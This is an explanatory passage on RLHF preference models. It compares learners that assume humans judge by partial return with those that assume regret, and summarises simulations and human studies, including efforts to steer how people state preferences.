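Each model uses the Boltzmann rule to turn differences in its measure into preferences. At α = 1, someone who judges by partial return prefers the winning gamble to the safe action 95% of the time. Someone who judges by regret prefers the safe action to either gamble 62% of the time and is indifferent between winning and losing. The change in expected return gives the same preferences as partial return here, because all three runs start in the same state and include the whole payoff. The two measures differ when a recording stops early, for example just before a speeding car hits a wall.

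Both ways of judging make sense, but the learner has to know which one the person is using. Suppose people judge decisions and the learner thinks they are judging partial returns. With the safe action fixed at 2, it concludes that winning and losing are each worth 1.5. This fits the preferences perfectly and leads to the right choice at the original odds. But if the chance of winning rises to 60%, the learner still values the gamble at 1.5 when it is worth 3. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, cite a general result of this kind. A learner that makes this mistake recovers how far each action falls short of the best one, not the reward itself. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

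In the opposite case, people judge partial returns but the learner assumes they are judging decisions. The result depends on which recordings people see. If 30% of the recorded gambles are wins, matching the true odds, the learner estimates the prize at 4.9, close to the true 5. If the designers show wins and losses equally often, the estimate rises to 7.1 and the learner wrongly prefers the gamble.

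Knox and colleagues argue that judgments of decisions are also more informative. Their proof uses a safe action worth 0 and a gamble that is equally likely to win some positive amount or lose 10. Someone who always prefers the higher return ranks winning first, safety second and losing last, whatever the size of the win. The learner therefore can't tell a win of 9, which makes the gamble a bad choice, from a win of 11, which makes it a good one. If the person's preferences are noisy, how often they prefer one outcome to another can reveal the size of the win.

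In simulations, noisy preferences weren't always enough for the partial-return learner to succeed. Knox and colleagues generated small grids where a safe cell gave a reward of 50 and risky cells gave one of two rewards with equal probability. Each learner received 3,000 simulated preferences that matched its own assumption about how people judge. The regret learner found near-optimal policies in all ten grids for each of four reward settings. When the risky cells gave 1,000 or −50, the partial-return learner failed in all ten grids, even with noisy preferences, probably because the rewards were so far apart that the noise almost never changed a preference.

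The human data come from a delivery game in which a van had to reach a destination and avoid sheep. After training and comprehension checks, 50 people gave 1,812 preferences. The average log-loss was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for the partial-return model, and 0.69 for guessing. Rewards learned with the regret model also produced near-optimal driving more often when there was little data. The results show that people care about where a segment leads as well as the reward along the way. But the game was deterministic, so regret was the same as the change in expected return with its sign reversed, and the results can't show whether people ignore luck.

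### Asking people to judge differently

Instead of looking for the model that best describes people, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to get people to follow a chosen model. They displayed the relevant score next to each recording, trained people to calculate it, or reworded the question. The table gives the share of preferences that each model predicted correctly, first for a control group and then for people steered towards that model:

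| Method | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Display the score | 49% → 75% | 56% → 76% |
| Train people on the same task | 54% → 76% | 69% → 75% |
| Train people on a different task | 60% → 86% | 73% → 73% |
| Reword the question | 55% → 65% | 70% → 69% |

Displaying the score worked for both models, but it requires knowing the reward the learner is supposed to find. Training on a different task worked only for partial return. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret tired people out, and those people reported more difficulty focusing. The control groups' preferences were already closer to regret, which also left less room for improvement.

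All of these tests used deterministic games. A further experiment added tunnels that sent the van to a random exit, so a sensible decision could have a bad result. Three groups of ten people compared paths. The first was asked "Which path do you prefer?", the second which path showed better decision-making, and the third which path they would prefer to start with. The third question was meant to favor answers based on the change in expected return.

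In the first group, the change in expected return predicted 67.8% of preferences and regret predicted 65.9%. Neither of the other questions significantly shifted people's preferences towards its intended model. Asking about decision-making even lowered the regret model's accuracy to 61.2%, but not significantly. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to testing whether people reward luck, and the results don't support either answer. The two measures agree on any segment that doesn't use a tunnel, which probably explains some of the similarity in their accuracy.

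Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also suggest collecting both kinds of judgment. Comparisons of outcomes show that winning a lottery is better than losing it, while comparisons of decisions show whether buying the ticket was a good idea. Together, they could measure the attitude to luck that demonstrations leave unclear. In the running example, comparisons of outcomes would show that the prize is worth 5. If the person's comparisons of decisions implied a value of 1.5 for the gamble, the person would be neutral about luck. A value of 3.81 would show the optimism of exponential utility at α = 1, but not whether it came from misjudging the odds or from enjoying the risk.
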